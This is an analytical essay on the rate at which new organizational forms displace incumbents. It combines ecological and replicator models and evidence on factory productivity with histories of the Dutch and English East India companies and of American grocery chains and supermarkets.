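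The two forms can coexist if each would grow when it was rare and the other filled the market. Suppose the market could support 100 firms of either form, with α₁₂ at 0.75 and α₂₁ at 0.5. The 100 incumbents would limit the first few newcomers only as much as 50 firms of the new form would, so the new form could grow. If the new form then filled the market, its 100 firms would limit the remaining incumbents only as much as 75 incumbents would, so incumbents could recover. The numbers stop changing at 40 incumbents and 80 firms of the new form, where N₁ + 0.75N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 100.

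If α₁₂ rises to 1.25 and everything else stays the same, the new form can still enter, but its 100 firms now hold incumbents back as much as 125 incumbents would, more than the market can support. The incumbents die out and the new form takes all 100 places.

This displacement is certain but slow. If both forms have an r of 0.2 per year, the log-odds of the new form's share of firms rise by 0.10 a year at first and by 0.05 a year at the end. The new form takes nearly 60 years to go from 10% to 90% of firms, compared with 44 if the initial rate had held.

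### How a better form can lose

In these equations, the outcome can also depend on which form arrives first. Suppose both carrying capacities are still 100 and the growth rates are equal, but α₁₂ is 1.5 and α₂₁ is 1.2. Each new-form firm then harms incumbents more than each incumbent harms the new form. Yet 100 incumbents limit the new form's growth as much as 120 of its own firms would, which exceeds its carrying capacity, so a few newcomers cannot grow in number. The new form wins only if it starts with more than two firms for every five incumbents, or more than about 29% of all firms.

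Many theories of organizations rule out such outcomes by assuming what Carroll and Harrison (1994), in *On the Historical Efficiency of Competition Between Organizational Populations*, call historical efficiency. This means that competition was bound to produce the mix of organizations that exists at any time, whatever the historical details. Carroll and Harrison tested this assumption by simulating competing populations whose founding and death rates depended on density, in line with earlier empirical research. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, explain that the organizational forms in these simulations differed only in how much each held back its rival, and the superior form was the one that did so more.

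When the inferior form entered first, the number of superior firms rose for a while because there were still few inferior firms. As the inferior firms multiplied, their combined competitive pressure drove the number of superior firms to zero. Carroll and Harrison conclude that history can often produce a different outcome than historical efficiency implies. The simulated populations also took a very long time to settle, according to the 2017 journal introduction *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*. A form that holds most of a market today may therefore be neither the most efficient nor the eventual winner.

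In the simulations, the superior form grew at first even when it later disappeared, so early growth doesn't prove that a form will win. But the simulations probably exaggerate how well a head start protects incumbents. The model tracks numbers of firms whose characteristics never change, so incumbents can't convert to the superior form, nor can one superior firm grow to serve the customers of fifty inferior ones.

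### When luck lasts

Denrell and colleagues found that competition can fail to favor better firms even when no firm has a head start. They simulated markets of 50 firms. Each firm had an equal chance of having a skill of 1 or 0, and its performance was its skill plus a random amount of luck that it kept for life. In each period, the worst-performing 10% closed, and new firms with the same chance of being skilled replaced them. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each kind of luck.

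The proportion of skilled firms kept rising if luck followed a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. If extreme values were much more common, the proportion rose at first and then fell back toward the 50% found among new entrants.

This is because firms need extremely high performance to survive many rounds, and skill adds at most one point to it. With the second kind of luck (a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom), about 63% of new firms that score above 2 are skilled, but only 51% of those that score above 20 are. With normal luck, 87% of those that score above 2 are skilled, and 98% of those that score above 4 are.

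The results depend heavily on how long luck lasts. When firms drew new luck in every period, the proportion of skilled firms rose steadily under both distributions, because no firm could stay lucky for long. Real firms have both brief luck, such as a good month for orders, and lasting luck, such as a cheap site or an early exclusive contract, which can help a firm for decades. An incumbent's long survival is therefore poor evidence that it could match a newcomer's costs.

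Size can also protect weak incumbents. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by William Barnett, which assumes that institutional advantages keep large organizations' failure rates low even when they compete poorly. Small organizations lack that protection, so only the strong competitors among them should survive. Barnett predicted that large survivors would therefore put less competitive pressure on their rivals than small survivors would, and found that they did. So an industry's largest firms may be easier to beat in the market than their low failure rates suggest.

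### What counts of firms leave out

In American brewing, the number of firms was a poor guide to market share. Carroll and Anand Swaminathan identified 200 breweries in late 1989, of which 25 were mass producers, 71 were microbreweries and 104 were brewpubs, which sell beer where they brew it. The two new forms made up 88% of breweries but had a minimal share of the market. A curve fitted to the number of firms would therefore wrongly show the mass producers as almost displaced.

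Carroll defends counting every firm, however small, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. A rule that left out carmakers producing fewer than ten cars a year would have excluded Buick and Olds in their early days. Counts are therefore useful for detecting a new kind of firm early, but they don't measure how far it has displaced incumbents.

Some ecologists do take size into account. *The Ecological Dynamics of Organizational Change* (1994) separates density from mass, the total size of the organizations in a market. Carroll notes that many later tests of density dependence control for size, but those tests are still designed to explain openings and closures. Geroski points out that some existing firms also grow faster than others because markets reward them differently, and that ecologists' models usually leave this out.

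Ecologists also seldom measure efficiency directly. In Carroll and Harrison's simulations, a superior form is one with a larger competitive effect on its rival, whether or not its costs are lower. An analyst can't derive a competition coefficient from a cost advantage before the two forms have competed. Forecasting a share of sales from lower costs requires the growth gap, which is the difference in yearly growth between more efficient and average firms. Economists estimate this gap from the records of individual businesses.

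## How strongly markets reward more efficient firms

If one kind of firm can make the same goods at two thirds of the usual cost, competition should eventually give it more of the market. How long this takes depends on the growth gap. Economists have estimated the gap from factory and company records in several countries, and many of their estimates are small. With the gap typical of established US manufacturers, a kind of firm with that cost advantage would need most of a century to take over an industry.

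### The replicator equation

Let xᵢ be firm i's share of a market, gᵢ the yearly growth rate of its sales, and ḡ the average growth rate of all firms, weighted by their shares. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

A firm gains market share only if it grows faster than the market as a whole. Suppose three bakeries sell $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000 of bread a month, and over a year their sales grow by 2%, 5% and 10%. The largest now sells $51,000 out of a total of $104,500, so its share has fallen from 50% to 48.8% even though its sales grew.

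So far the equation is only arithmetic. It becomes a theory when we add the claim that a firm's growth depends on its efficiency. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) tests a version in which firms with above-average productivity gain market share and the rest lose it.

With only two kinds of firm, the equation produces the logistic curve. Let the new form have a share x and a growth rate g_N, and let incumbents grow at g_O. The market's average growth rate is xg_N + (1 − x)g_O, so the new form grows faster than the average by (1 − x)(g_N − g_O). Substituting this into the replicator equation gives

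dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g_N − g_O)

This is the logistic equation again, with g_N − g_O as the displacement rate s.

The curve is logistic only if that difference stays constant. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the same equation to two kinds of trader and lets the advantage of one kind shrink as it becomes more common. If a new form grows 16 percentage points a year faster than incumbents while it is rare, but loses 4 points of that lead for every 10% of the market it takes, its share stops rising at 40%. The lead might shrink because the new form wins the easiest customers first. Its share can therefore level off even if no law or customer loyalty protects the old form.

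### The growth gap in American factories

Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, estimated the growth gap from about two million yearly records of US factories between 1981 and 2010. They measured each plant's productivity as its output relative to the labor, capital, materials and energy it used, and compared that with the average for its industry that year. They then measured how much the plant's employment changed over the next year, counting a closure as the loss of all its jobs. They adjusted for plant and parent-firm size and for local economic conditions.

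A plant one standard deviation above its industry's mean was about 1.5 times as productive as the average plant. The table shows how much faster such plants grew, in percentage points a year. The takeover times in brackets are 4.39 divided by the growth gap, and assume a hypothetical kind of firm whose plants all have this advantage and never lose it.

| Plants belonging to | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
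|---|---|---|---|
| Young high-tech firms | 13 (34 years) | 16 (27 years) | 9 (49 years) |
| Mature high-tech firms | 6 (73 years) | 5 (88 years) | 3 (146 years) |
| Other young firms | 10 (44 years) | 9 (49 years) | 6 (73 years) |
| Other mature firms | 5 (88 years) | 5 (88 years) | just under 5 (about 90 years) |

In the 1990s and 2000s, the same productivity advantage brought young high-tech firms (those less than five years old) about three times as much extra growth as it did mature ones. High-tech industries here include computers, semiconductors, drugs and aerospace. This may be because young firms are still learning how good they are, and expand or close quickly as they find out.

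A new form might have an advantage larger than 50%. The estimates assume that growth rises in proportion to the logarithm of productivity, so they can be rescaled for larger advantages. For young high-tech firms in the 1990s, dividing the 16-point gap by the standard deviation of log productivity, 0.40, gives a response of 0.40. A form twice as productive as its rivals would then have an s of 0.40 × ln 2, or 0.28, and a takeover time of 16 years. For mature high-tech firms in the 2000s, the response was only 0.075 and the same form would need 84 years, so the market's response can matter more than the size of the advantage.

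### What the takeover times assume

The gaps compare a productive plant with the average one, but incumbents vary. If productivity follows a bell curve, about one plant in six is already at least one standard deviation above the mean. A new kind of firm with that advantage would take business from weak incumbents first. Strong incumbents would then make up more of the remaining competition, so the newcomers' lead over their average competitor would narrow.

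A plant's lead also fades. Decker and colleagues estimated that 60% to 70% of it remained a year later, although their data were not ideal for measuring this. Suppose plants with 10% of a market begin with the largest gap in the table, 16 points, and keep 65% of their lead each year. Their log-odds rise by 0.16 in the first year and by 0.46 in total, so their market share levels off at about 15%. A form's lead could last longer than a single plant's if it came from a way of working that all its firms shared, but rivals could copy that way of working. If a form's advantage does wear off, the takeover times in the table are too short.

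Other features of the data make the estimated times too long. The growth figures include closures but leave out new plants, because new plants have no earlier productivity to compare. If a company succeeds with one factory and builds five more, the five new ones add nothing to the measured growth gap. The figures also track jobs instead of sales, so they would leave out much of the growth of a kind of firm that needed few workers.

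The choice of productivity measure also makes a large difference. The 2018 estimates use revenue productivity, which can understate the efficiency of plants that charge low prices. For the published paper, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) preferred a measure that reflects both technical efficiency and demand for the plant's products. The *Online Appendix for "Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity"* includes estimates that use this measure and correct for a plant's starting employment entering both sides of the calculation. They imply that in the early 1980s, a plant one standard deviation above the mean in productivity grew faster than an average plant by about 20 percentage points a year in young firms and 14 in mature ones, which would give takeover times of 22 and 31 years. Thirty years later the gaps were about 14 and 12 points.

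The 14-point figure for mature firms is nearly three times the 5 or 6 points in the table, partly because the two figures define an advantage differently. A plant whose products have become popular will grow whether or not its costs are low, so the larger figure suits a kind of firm that offers something customers prefer. The smaller figure may be closer for a kind of firm that only saves money.

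### Why productivity explains so little of firms' growth

In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues found that productivity explained roughly 3% to 5% of the variation in growth among French and Italian industrial firms. They also report that more efficient firms earned persistently higher profits, but that neither productivity nor profit had much connection with growth. The weak link between profit and growth casts doubt on Peterka's formula, which assumes that producers reinvest their profits in new capacity. An efficient firm can instead keep its prices up and pay the extra profit to its owners.

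More productive firms can still displace incumbents when productivity explains only 3% to 5% of the variance in growth. Firms grow and shrink for many other reasons, such as a lost contract or a new product, and these can hide a steady advantage in any one year. If productivity explains a fraction R² of the variance in growth, a firm one standard deviation above average in productivity grows faster than the average firm by √R² times the standard deviation of growth. In France that standard deviation was about 20 points, so an R² of 3% to 5% implies a gap of 3.5 to 4.5 points and a takeover time of roughly 100 to 130 years. The conversion is rough because Bottazzi's team measured changes within the same firms over time, not lasting differences between firms, but the result is close to the American figures for mature firms.

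The later study by Dosi and colleagues covered 36,144 manufacturers with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. Productivity, measured as value added per employee, explained more of the variance in sales growth than in the earlier study, with a median across industries of 19% in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in Britain. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity. A firm that became 10% more productive relative to its industry grew about 2 percentage points faster that year, while one that had been 10% ahead for years grew hardly any faster than its rivals.

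Taken literally, that result would rule out displacement through lower costs. For a new kind of firm to grow from 10% to 90% of a market, the log-odds of its market share must rise by 4.39, and each one-unit increase in log productivity adds only about 0.2. Its productivity relative to its rivals would have to rise more than a billionfold.

Dosi and colleagues offer a more plausible reading, which is that each of their broad industries contains several separate markets. A Fiat 500 does not compete with a Ferrari, so a difference in productivity between the two carmakers does little to predict which will gain customers. But an improvement at Fiat helps it against other makers of small cars. If this reading is right, a lasting advantage could still win share from direct competitors without the method detecting it. Decker's team compared plants within narrower industries, which may be one reason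 they found that the level of productivity mattered.

Part of the link between changes in productivity and growth may also arise because growth raises measured productivity. For example, a firm that wins a large order will sell more per worker until it hires. Dosi and colleagues accept that such effects could inflate their estimates, and argue that this makes the weak link they found more striking.

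They found no sign that markets in Britain and the United States, which have a reputation for tougher competition, rewarded productive firms more than markets in France and Germany did. They also split each industry's productivity growth into improvements within firms and shifts of employment between them. The shifts contributed a median of 10% of the growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. The negative figure means jobs moved, on balance, toward less productive firms.

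### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The reward for efficiency seems to have weakened in Europe too. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) applied the American method to 19 countries. In most of them, employment became less responsive to productivity, typically by 2% to 6% a year, though the trend was statistically clear in only about half. Responses ranged from 0.01 to 0.15 across countries, compared with 0.08 in the United States in the 2000s on a comparable measure. For a kind of firm 1.5 times as productive as its rivals, the American response implies a growth gap of 3 percentage points a year and a takeover time of about 135 years. The highest European response implies a gap of 6 points and a takeover time of about 72 years, while the lowest implies more than a thousand years.

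The decline may have different causes in the United States and Europe. Decker and colleagues attributed the American decline to the rising cost of hiring, firing and otherwise adjusting a firm's size. Biondi and colleagues found little support for that explanation in German manufacturing. Productive firms there had widened the margin between their prices and costs, and had shifted to methods that used less labor. A new kind of firm that did the same would be slow to take customers and even slower to take jobs. However, the shift in methods can't fully explain the decline, because the movement of sales between European firms also slowed.

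In *Measuring Creative Destruction*, Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much US public companies lose when others innovate. They used language models to compare the technologies described in each company's annual reports with other companies' recent patents, weighted by the patents' value. Between 1997 and 2019, companies one standard deviation more exposed to others' inventions had profit growth about 11% lower over one year and 29% lower over five, and they also lost market share. The five-year loss averages around 6 points a year, close to the growth gap for mature factories, though this figure is for profits. The exposure measure leaves out unpatented new business models, which include most new organizational forms.

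### Entry and exit

Nearly all these estimates cover growth among existing firms. In some sectors, though, most of the change comes from openings and closures, as when national chains replaced single shops in US retail. According to an abstract in the US Census Bureau's list of working papers, young firms as a group have faster productivity growth almost entirely because weak ones close or shrink and strong ones take over their business.

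Openings can change a forecast a great deal. A growth gap of 5 points between a new form of firm and incumbents gives a takeover time of 88 years. If openings also add 20% a year to the new form's sales but only 2% to the incumbents', s rises from 0.05 to about 0.23 and the takeover time falls to 19 years. But Dosi and colleagues cite evidence that about half of new firms close within five years, and studies disagree about how much this turnover adds to productivity.

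Efficiency also doesn't predict very reliably which firms close. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed US firms founded in 2004 through their first eight years. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the difference in survival. Markets rewarded productivity more strongly in services and low-tech sectors than elsewhere, so estimates based on factories may understate the reward in the sectors where most new firms start.

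### What a fast displacement requires

A takeover in ten years, about as long as the basic oxygen furnace took, requires an s of 0.44. The largest gap in the 2018 factory estimates accounts for 0.16 of that, and the usual gap for mature firms accounts for only 0.05, so other factors must account for the rest.

One candidate is a much larger productivity advantage. If firms' growth responded to productivity as strongly as it did among young high-tech firms in the 1990s, the new form would have to be three times as productive as its rivals, which is conceivable. If it responded only as strongly as it did among mature high-tech firms in the 2000s, the new form would have to be about 350 times as productive. A large advantage is therefore enough only where customers can switch easily and firms can expand quickly.

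Displacement can also be fast when new firms and branches open rapidly, usually with outside investors' money. It can be faster still when incumbents convert to the new form, because they already have customers, buildings and capital. If incumbents with a tenth of the old form's sales converted each year, conversion alone would add 0.20 to the displacement rate when the two forms had equal shares. A war or a change in the law can also move a large share of the market at once.

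## Joint-stock companies

A joint-stock company sells shares to raise money for one common business. Just after 1600, a Dutch joint-stock company and an English one began trading with Asia, and within twenty years they were sending about 70% of the ships that left Europe for Asian ports. They had most of the advantages that can speed up displacement. Outside investors paid for their ships, existing partnerships merged into the Dutch company, both governments barred domestic rivals, and the companies fought their competitors at sea. The speed of their rise therefore reflects much more than lower costs.

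### What the company added to the partnership

Around 1500, merchants in Europe and Asia traded alone, in family firms or in small partnerships. Partnerships suited short voyages better than long ones. Suppose four merchants put £1,000 each into a ship, and one dies while it is at sea. If the heirs want their quarter back, the other three must find £1,000 or sell the ship. Partners in a single voyage also had nothing to offset their losses if it failed. *Going the Distance* (Harris, 2020), a history of trade between Europe and Asia, describes a group of German and Italian families who sent three ships to India in 1505 and made a profit of at least 150%. On the next voyage, two of the three German ships sank, and the investors lost heavily.

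Medieval churches and towns already used corporations, legal bodies that could own property, go to court and outlive their members. The founders of the English East India Company (1600) and the Dutch East India Company (VOC, 1602) used the same legal form to hold pooled business capital. Investors in the Dutch company could not withdraw their money at will, but they could sell their shares. If the four merchants had owned such shares, the heirs could have sold theirs to a stranger without affecting the ship. Investors also had to trust the state not to seize the pooled capital. Harris argues that in 1600 only England and the Dutch Republic had governments constrained enough to make that promise believable.

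The VOC's charter ran for 21 years and barred investors from withdrawing their capital for the first ten. Investors paid in 6.4 million guilders over four years. Most of them had no vote and saw no accounts. They received no dividend until 1610, when the company paid them in spices, and in 1612 it extended the bar on withdrawals to the rest of the charter. But they could easily sell their shares by paying a small fee and having the sale entered in the company's books in front of two directors. About a third of the shares in the company's Amsterdam branch changed hands in the first decade.

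The English company was closer to a partnership at first. It raised money for each voyage separately and paid back the principal and profit at the end, partly because London had no market where shareholders could easily sell their shares.

At least one earlier business had as much capital. Harris estimates that the Fugger family of Augsburg had a fortune of about 8.5 million guilders in 1525, adjusted for later inflation, which was more than either company raised at the start. But few families were that rich, whereas the companies could raise money from thousands of strangers. Limited liability, which protects shareholders' own property from a company's creditors, cannot explain the companies' early success, because it developed fully only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

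### The speed of the takeover at sea

*The limits of globalization in the early modern world* (De Vries, 2010) counts all the European ships that left for Asia around the Cape of Good Hope in each decade. Dividing Harris's counts of company ships by these totals gives the companies' share of departures.

| Decade | All ships | Ships of the Dutch and English companies | Companies' share | Log-odds |
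|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1591–1600 | 111 | 0 | 0% | undefined |
| 1601–10 | 166 | at least 76 | at least 46% | at least −0.17 |
| 1611–20 | 275 | 194 | 71% | 0.87 |
| 1621–30 | 269 | 199 | 74% | 1.04 |

The figure for 1601–10 covers only the VOC, so the true share was higher.

Log-odds are undefined at a share of zero, so the calculation needs an assumed starting share. If the companies had 10% of sailings in 1602, when the VOC received its charter, their log-odds rose by 3.07 by the mid-1610s, which gives a displacement rate of 0.23 and a takeover time of 19 years.

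The later stages were much slower. Portugal, which had dominated the route before the companies arrived, sent 60 of the 269 ships in the 1620s and 19 of the 400 in the 1680s. Everyone else's share, nearly all of it held by companies, rose from 78% to 95%, which gives an s of only 0.029, equivalent to a takeover time of 150 years. If their share followed this path, the companies passed 90% in the late 1650s, about 55 years after they passed 10%. A single logistic curve with that takeover time would have an s of 0.08, which is too low for the first fifteen years and too high for the rest of the century.

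Harris's summary of the seventeenth century puts the corporations' share of its 3,187 sailings at close to 95%, which seems too high. Portugal sent 126 ships in the 1610s and 1620s and at least 19 in each of the other eight decades, or at least 278 in total. Even without the 13 that sailed for a short-lived Portuguese company, these made up more than 8% of all sailings. The 95% figure fits the 1680s, but applying it to the whole century would date the takeover too early.

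### Partnerships, caravans and the Portuguese crown

Joint-stock companies displaced several older kinds of firm at different speeds, and the Dutch merchant partnership disappeared fastest. Dutch merchants began sailing to Asia in the 1590s in partnerships formed for one voyage at a time. They sent 65 ships in 14 fleets before they merged (Bensassi, 2010, *From Regional to Intercontinental Trade*), and competition among them drove profits down. In 1602 they merged into the VOC, whose charter barred everyone else in the Dutch Republic from the route.

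The partnerships' share of Dutch sailings to Asia therefore fell from 100% to nothing almost at once. Because they were converted into the VOC, and a legal ban backed the conversion, a displacement rate calculated from this fall would be useless for forecasting. The historian Michiel van Groesen notes that more Dutch than Portuguese ships rounded the Cape in the three years after 1599. Dutch partnerships had thus overtaken Portugal before the VOC existed, and much of the VOC's early share was trade they had already won.

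The overland trade lasted longer. Before 1500, merchants had passed Asian goods from one group to another through the Middle East to Europe. Portugal's sea route took some of this business, but from the 1540s the land routes regained a substantial share of Europe's pepper, spices and silk. De Vries finds that Dutch and English shipping ended competition from the land routes by 1620. A truce with Spain in 1609 had opened the Mediterranean to Dutch ships, which brought Asian goods to Venice, Livorno and Smyrna. Trade through the Middle East continued, but it now served Persia and the Ottoman Empire.

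Nobody can measure the full overland flow, so any estimate of how fast it declined depends on a guess about its size. If the land routes carried half of Europe's Asian imports in 1590 and 5% in 1620, s was about 0.10 and the takeover time was 45 years. If they carried only a third in 1590, the takeover time was 59 years.

De Vries estimates that before Portugal opened the sea route, Europe imported 1,300 to 1,500 tons of pepper and fine spices a year. Around 1620 it imported about 4,500 tons, all by sea. So about a third of the sea trade in these goods replaced the overland trade, and the rest was new. Because the market was growing, the companies could gain share without taking an equal amount of business from anyone.

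The third incumbent, the Portuguese crown, ran the sea route as a royal monopoly and contracted out parts of it when it needed money. One contractor, Konrad Rott of Augsburg, agreed to buy pepper in India, ship it to Lisbon and sell it across Europe. Rott sold more than half of the venture to other merchants but still carried more risk than one man's fortune could cover, and he went bankrupt in 1580.

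The Portuguese crown lost its dominance even though it sent almost as many ships as before. Portugal sent nearly all of the 70 ships that sailed in the 1580s and still sent 66 in the 1610s, but its share fell to 24% because others were now sending 209.

### How far the answer depends on the measure

Counts of ships can mislead because ships differ in size. Portugal sent 151 ships in the first decade of the sixteenth century and 50 in the 1570s, but the total tonnage was almost identical, at about 42,900 tons, because the average ship had tripled in size. The ships that returned in the 1570s had two thirds more total cargo capacity than those that returned in the first decade.

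Portuguese ships were still larger than most of their rivals after 1600. If they kept the average size of the 1580s, about 860 tons, Portugal had 34% of outbound tonnage in the 1610s, compared with 24% of ships. The displacement rate, s, from the 1610s to the 1680s is about 0.026 by either measure, because a constant difference in size shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every date and leaves the slope unchanged. A count of firms is therefore enough to estimate the rate, though not the share, if the two forms' relative sizes stay the same.

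Whether we count departures or arrivals matters more. De Vries considers the tonnage that returned to Europe the best guide to economic performance, because ships went out carrying mostly silver and came back full of goods to sell. In the 1610s, 275 ships left and only 108 arrived. Some sank, but the companies kept many in Asia to trade between its ports. If Portuguese ships had returned as often as they did in the 1570s, when 39 arrived for every 50 that left, everyone else's ships would have made up only 52% of arrivals, compared with 76% of departures. Their actual share of arrivals was probably higher, since Portugal's losses had risen by then.

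The answer also depends on how a joint-stock company is defined. If the definition requires locked-in capital, it might exclude the English company in its early years. Counting only the VOC's 117 ships would cut the joint-stock share of departures in the 1610s from 71% to 43%.

### Whether the companies were more efficient

The Danish historian Niels Steensgaard argued in 1973 that the companies' arrival in Asia marked a "commercial revolution" (recounted in Markovits 2022, *The Western Conquest of the Silk Routes*). Harris agrees that the companies pursued profit in a way that Portugal's royal enterprise did not. He argues that the joint-stock form let the Dutch and English deploy more capital, ships and agents than any rival form could, and that their skill in shipping and war can't fully explain their success.

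Harris uses the number of ships as the main evidence for efficiency, because profits and transport costs are too hard to compare across such different regions. But the companies' growing share of ships is the displacement to be explained, so it can't show that efficiency was the cause.

Prices are a more independent test. De Vries reports that pepper prices in Amsterdam and London fell by half between the 1590s and the 1620s, and by half again by the 1670s. The companies could hardly have kept expanding at those prices if their costs had not fallen. Their ships were also safer. The VOC lost fewer than one in 25 over its whole history, while Portugal lost nearly one in five on the route between 1600 and 1650. Enemy attacks caused only a small part of Portugal's losses. However, pepper had been getting cheaper relative to wages and grain throughout the sixteenth century, before either company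 existed, and some of the later fall must have come from competition between the Dutch, the English and the Portuguese.

The VOC also relied on force and market power. It captured Portuguese forts from Ceylon to Malacca, and Bensassi describes how it uprooted spice trees to limit the supply. Making cloves scarcer could raise its profits without making it more efficient. *Decay or defeat?*, a study of Portugal's decline in Asia between 1580 and 1645, argues that events there had weakened Portugal's position before the Dutch became a serious threat. De Vries adds that the ruler of Kanara, in southwestern India, repeatedly raised the price of pepper, and that by 1630 the Portuguese had given up the pepper trade as unprofitable.

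Other countries tried the form with much less success. Portugal set up an East India company in 1628, but private investors stayed away and the crown had to supply about 80% of the capital. The company sent 13 ships and closed after five years. France chartered companies in 1604, 1615 and 1626, and all three failed. A larger one, founded in 1664, sent about a quarter as many ships as the English company.

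Harris's explanation is that investors did not trust these kings to leave their money alone. This is plausible, but Harris concedes that the Dutch and English may also have had better technology, stronger navies and more successful economies, and that the effects of organization are hard to separate from these. If trust was the cause, the companies' advantage depended on both the joint-stock form and a government that investors trusted. A forecaster who applied the companies' displacement rate to a country without such a government would then overestimate how fast the form would spread.

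### Incorporated factories in imperial Russia

Factory records allow a closer comparison because they cover corporations and other firms in the same country and industries. *Factory Productivity and the Concession System of Incorporation in Late Imperial Russia* (Gregg 2020) compares factories owned by corporations with other factories between 1894 and 1908. Russian firms needed an expensive special concession from the state to incorporate, yet more than 4,000 obtained one before 1914. The study uses the *Imperial Russian Factory Database, 1894-1908* (2020), which draws on manufacturing censuses from 1894, 1900 and 1908. The database follows individual factories over time and records their revenue and number of workers, as well as their machine power in 1894 and 1908.

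Gregg found that corporations' factories were larger, more productive and more mechanized than others. But factories that were already productive were also more likely to incorporate, so these differences overstate the effect of incorporation. Suppose, for illustration, that corporate factories produce 40% more per worker than others but were already 25% ahead before they incorporated. Then they gained only 12% (1.40 divided by 1.25) afterward. In a market that rewarded productivity as strongly as American high-tech industries rewarded young firms in the 1990s, the takeover time would be 33 years with a 40% advantage and 97 years with a 12% advantage.

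Gregg therefore also looked at how factories changed after incorporating, and reports gains in productivity and machine power. *A Comment on Gregg*, in *Econ Journal Watch*, identifies many mistakes in the primary data and concludes that they leave the findings unsubstantiated. It also objects that the comparison does not account for other differences between corporations and other firms. This objection applies less to changes within the same factory than to comparisons between factories, but errors in the data could distort both. The Russian evidence is therefore too weak to use as an estimate of efficiency advantage in a forecast.

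The concession system also makes Russia a poor place to measure how fast the corporate form would spread without legal barriers. Gregg and Nafziger, in *The Births, Lives And Deaths Of Corporations In Late Imperial Russia*, study more than 2,500 corporations between 1899 and 1914 and conclude that institutional barriers to entry slowed the emergence of corporations. A slow rise in the number of Russian corporations could mean that few firms would have gained from the form, or that many would have but could not afford the concession.

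### When firms could choose another form

Many firms did not want to become corporations even when the law allowed it. *Putting the Corporation in its Place* (Guinnane, Harris and colleagues, 2007) compares Britain, the United States, France and Germany, and challenges the idea that the corporation is superior everywhere. It argues that the corporation had drawbacks that made it unattractive to small and medium-sized firms. The VOC's early investors had already faced one such drawback, because the directors could keep their money for years without giving them a vote. Those investors could sell their shares in Amsterdam, but a minority owner of a small workshop would struggle to find a buyer.

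The four countries eventually offered an intermediate form, the private limited liability company, which protects its owners from the firm's debts but does not sell shares to the public. Many firms chose it over the corporation. Germany introduced it first and most easily, and the United States last and with the most difficulty. Guinnane and colleagues found that firms kept using partnerships longer where the new form came late. American partnerships therefore lasted partly because firms lacked a suitable alternative, so their long survival does not prove that they were efficient.

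Estimates of how far the joint-stock company spread also depend on whether they include private companies, the intermediate form. The corporation's drawbacks matter least to large firms that need a lot of outside capital, so an analyst should estimate a separate ceiling on adoption for each size of firm. The rate at which the largest firms converted is a poor guide to whether small ones ever will.

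## Chain stores, supermarkets and discount retailers

Small firms dominated American retailing in 1900. People bought meat from a butcher, bread from a baker and other supplies from a general store, and most of these businesses had one owner and one shop. Three newer kinds of retailer have since taken much of their trade. A chain owns many shops and runs them from a head office. A supermarket is a very large self-service grocery shop, and a discount store sells clothes, tools and household goods in much the same way at low markups. A chain can own supermarkets, so the categories overlap and the rates in the table can't be added together.

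| New form | Market | Period | Share at start and end | s | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest grocery chains | Grocery sales | 1919–30 | 4.2% to 27.6% | 0.197 | 22 years |
| Supermarkets | Grocery sales | 1935–77 | 3.2% to 75.0% | 0.146 | 30 years |
| Discount stores | All retail sales | 1960–97 | 2.5% to 15.1% | 0.052 | 84 years |
| Firms with 100 or more shops | All retail sales | 1948–97 | 12.3% to 36.9% | 0.029 | 151 years |

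The grocery shares come from Ellickson's *The Evolution of the Supermarket Industry* (2011), the discount stores' sales from Jia's *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town* (2008), and the shares of the largest firms from *The Role of Retail Chains* by Jarmin, Klimek and Miranda (2009). Supermarkets leveled off at about 75% of grocery sales, so their takeover time runs from 7.5%, in about 1938, to 67.5%, in about 1968. The takeover times in the other rows are calculated without a ceiling. The last two are slow partly because all retail sales include cars and restaurant meals, which discount stores hardly sell.

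### How chains undercut independent grocers

The Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Company (A&P), which began in 1859 as a mail-order tea business, introduced what it called the economy store in 1912. Ordinary grocers at the time delivered orders, sold on credit and bought stock through several middlemen. A&P's economy stores dropped delivery, cut back on credit and all sold the same goods, many of them made in A&P's own factories. A&P also ran its own warehouses and trucks, and it got discounts from other manufacturers because of its size. It had 650 stores in 1914, 4,224 in 1919 and 14,000 in 1925.

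Suppose a manufacturer charges $1.00 for a can of coffee, a wholesaler adds 10% and an independent grocer adds 20%. The customer would pay $1.32. A chain that gets a 3% discount for buying in bulk and spends 6 cents moving the can through its own warehouse could add the same 20% and charge $1.24, about 6% less. Price studies from the late 1920s and early 1930s, which Ellickson cites, found that chains charged 4.5% to 14% less than independent grocers.

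Chains displaced incumbents faster than an advantage of that size would normally allow. If they had responded to it as strongly as young high-tech factories did in the 1990s, even a 14% advantage would have given an s of only 0.06 and a takeover time of 73 years. The actual rate was three times as high, probably because the chains were opening thousands of shops, a kind of growth the factory estimates leave out, and because shoppers could switch grocers immediately.

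### Why the chains stopped gaining

The five largest chains' share of grocery sales peaked at 29.3% in 1931 and fell to 25.7% by 1935. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1930 would have predicted that they would have half of all grocery sales by 1935, because the log-odds of their share had risen by 0.18 a year from 1919 to 1925 and by 0.22 a year from 1925 to 1930.

The five chains gained almost five percentage points of market share between 1929 and 1931, while the economy was collapsing, which is evidence against the Depression as the explanation. A fall in total spending doesn't change market shares unless it hurts some firms more than others. The Depression could have hurt chains that insisted on cash, but it also gave shoppers more reason to look for low prices.

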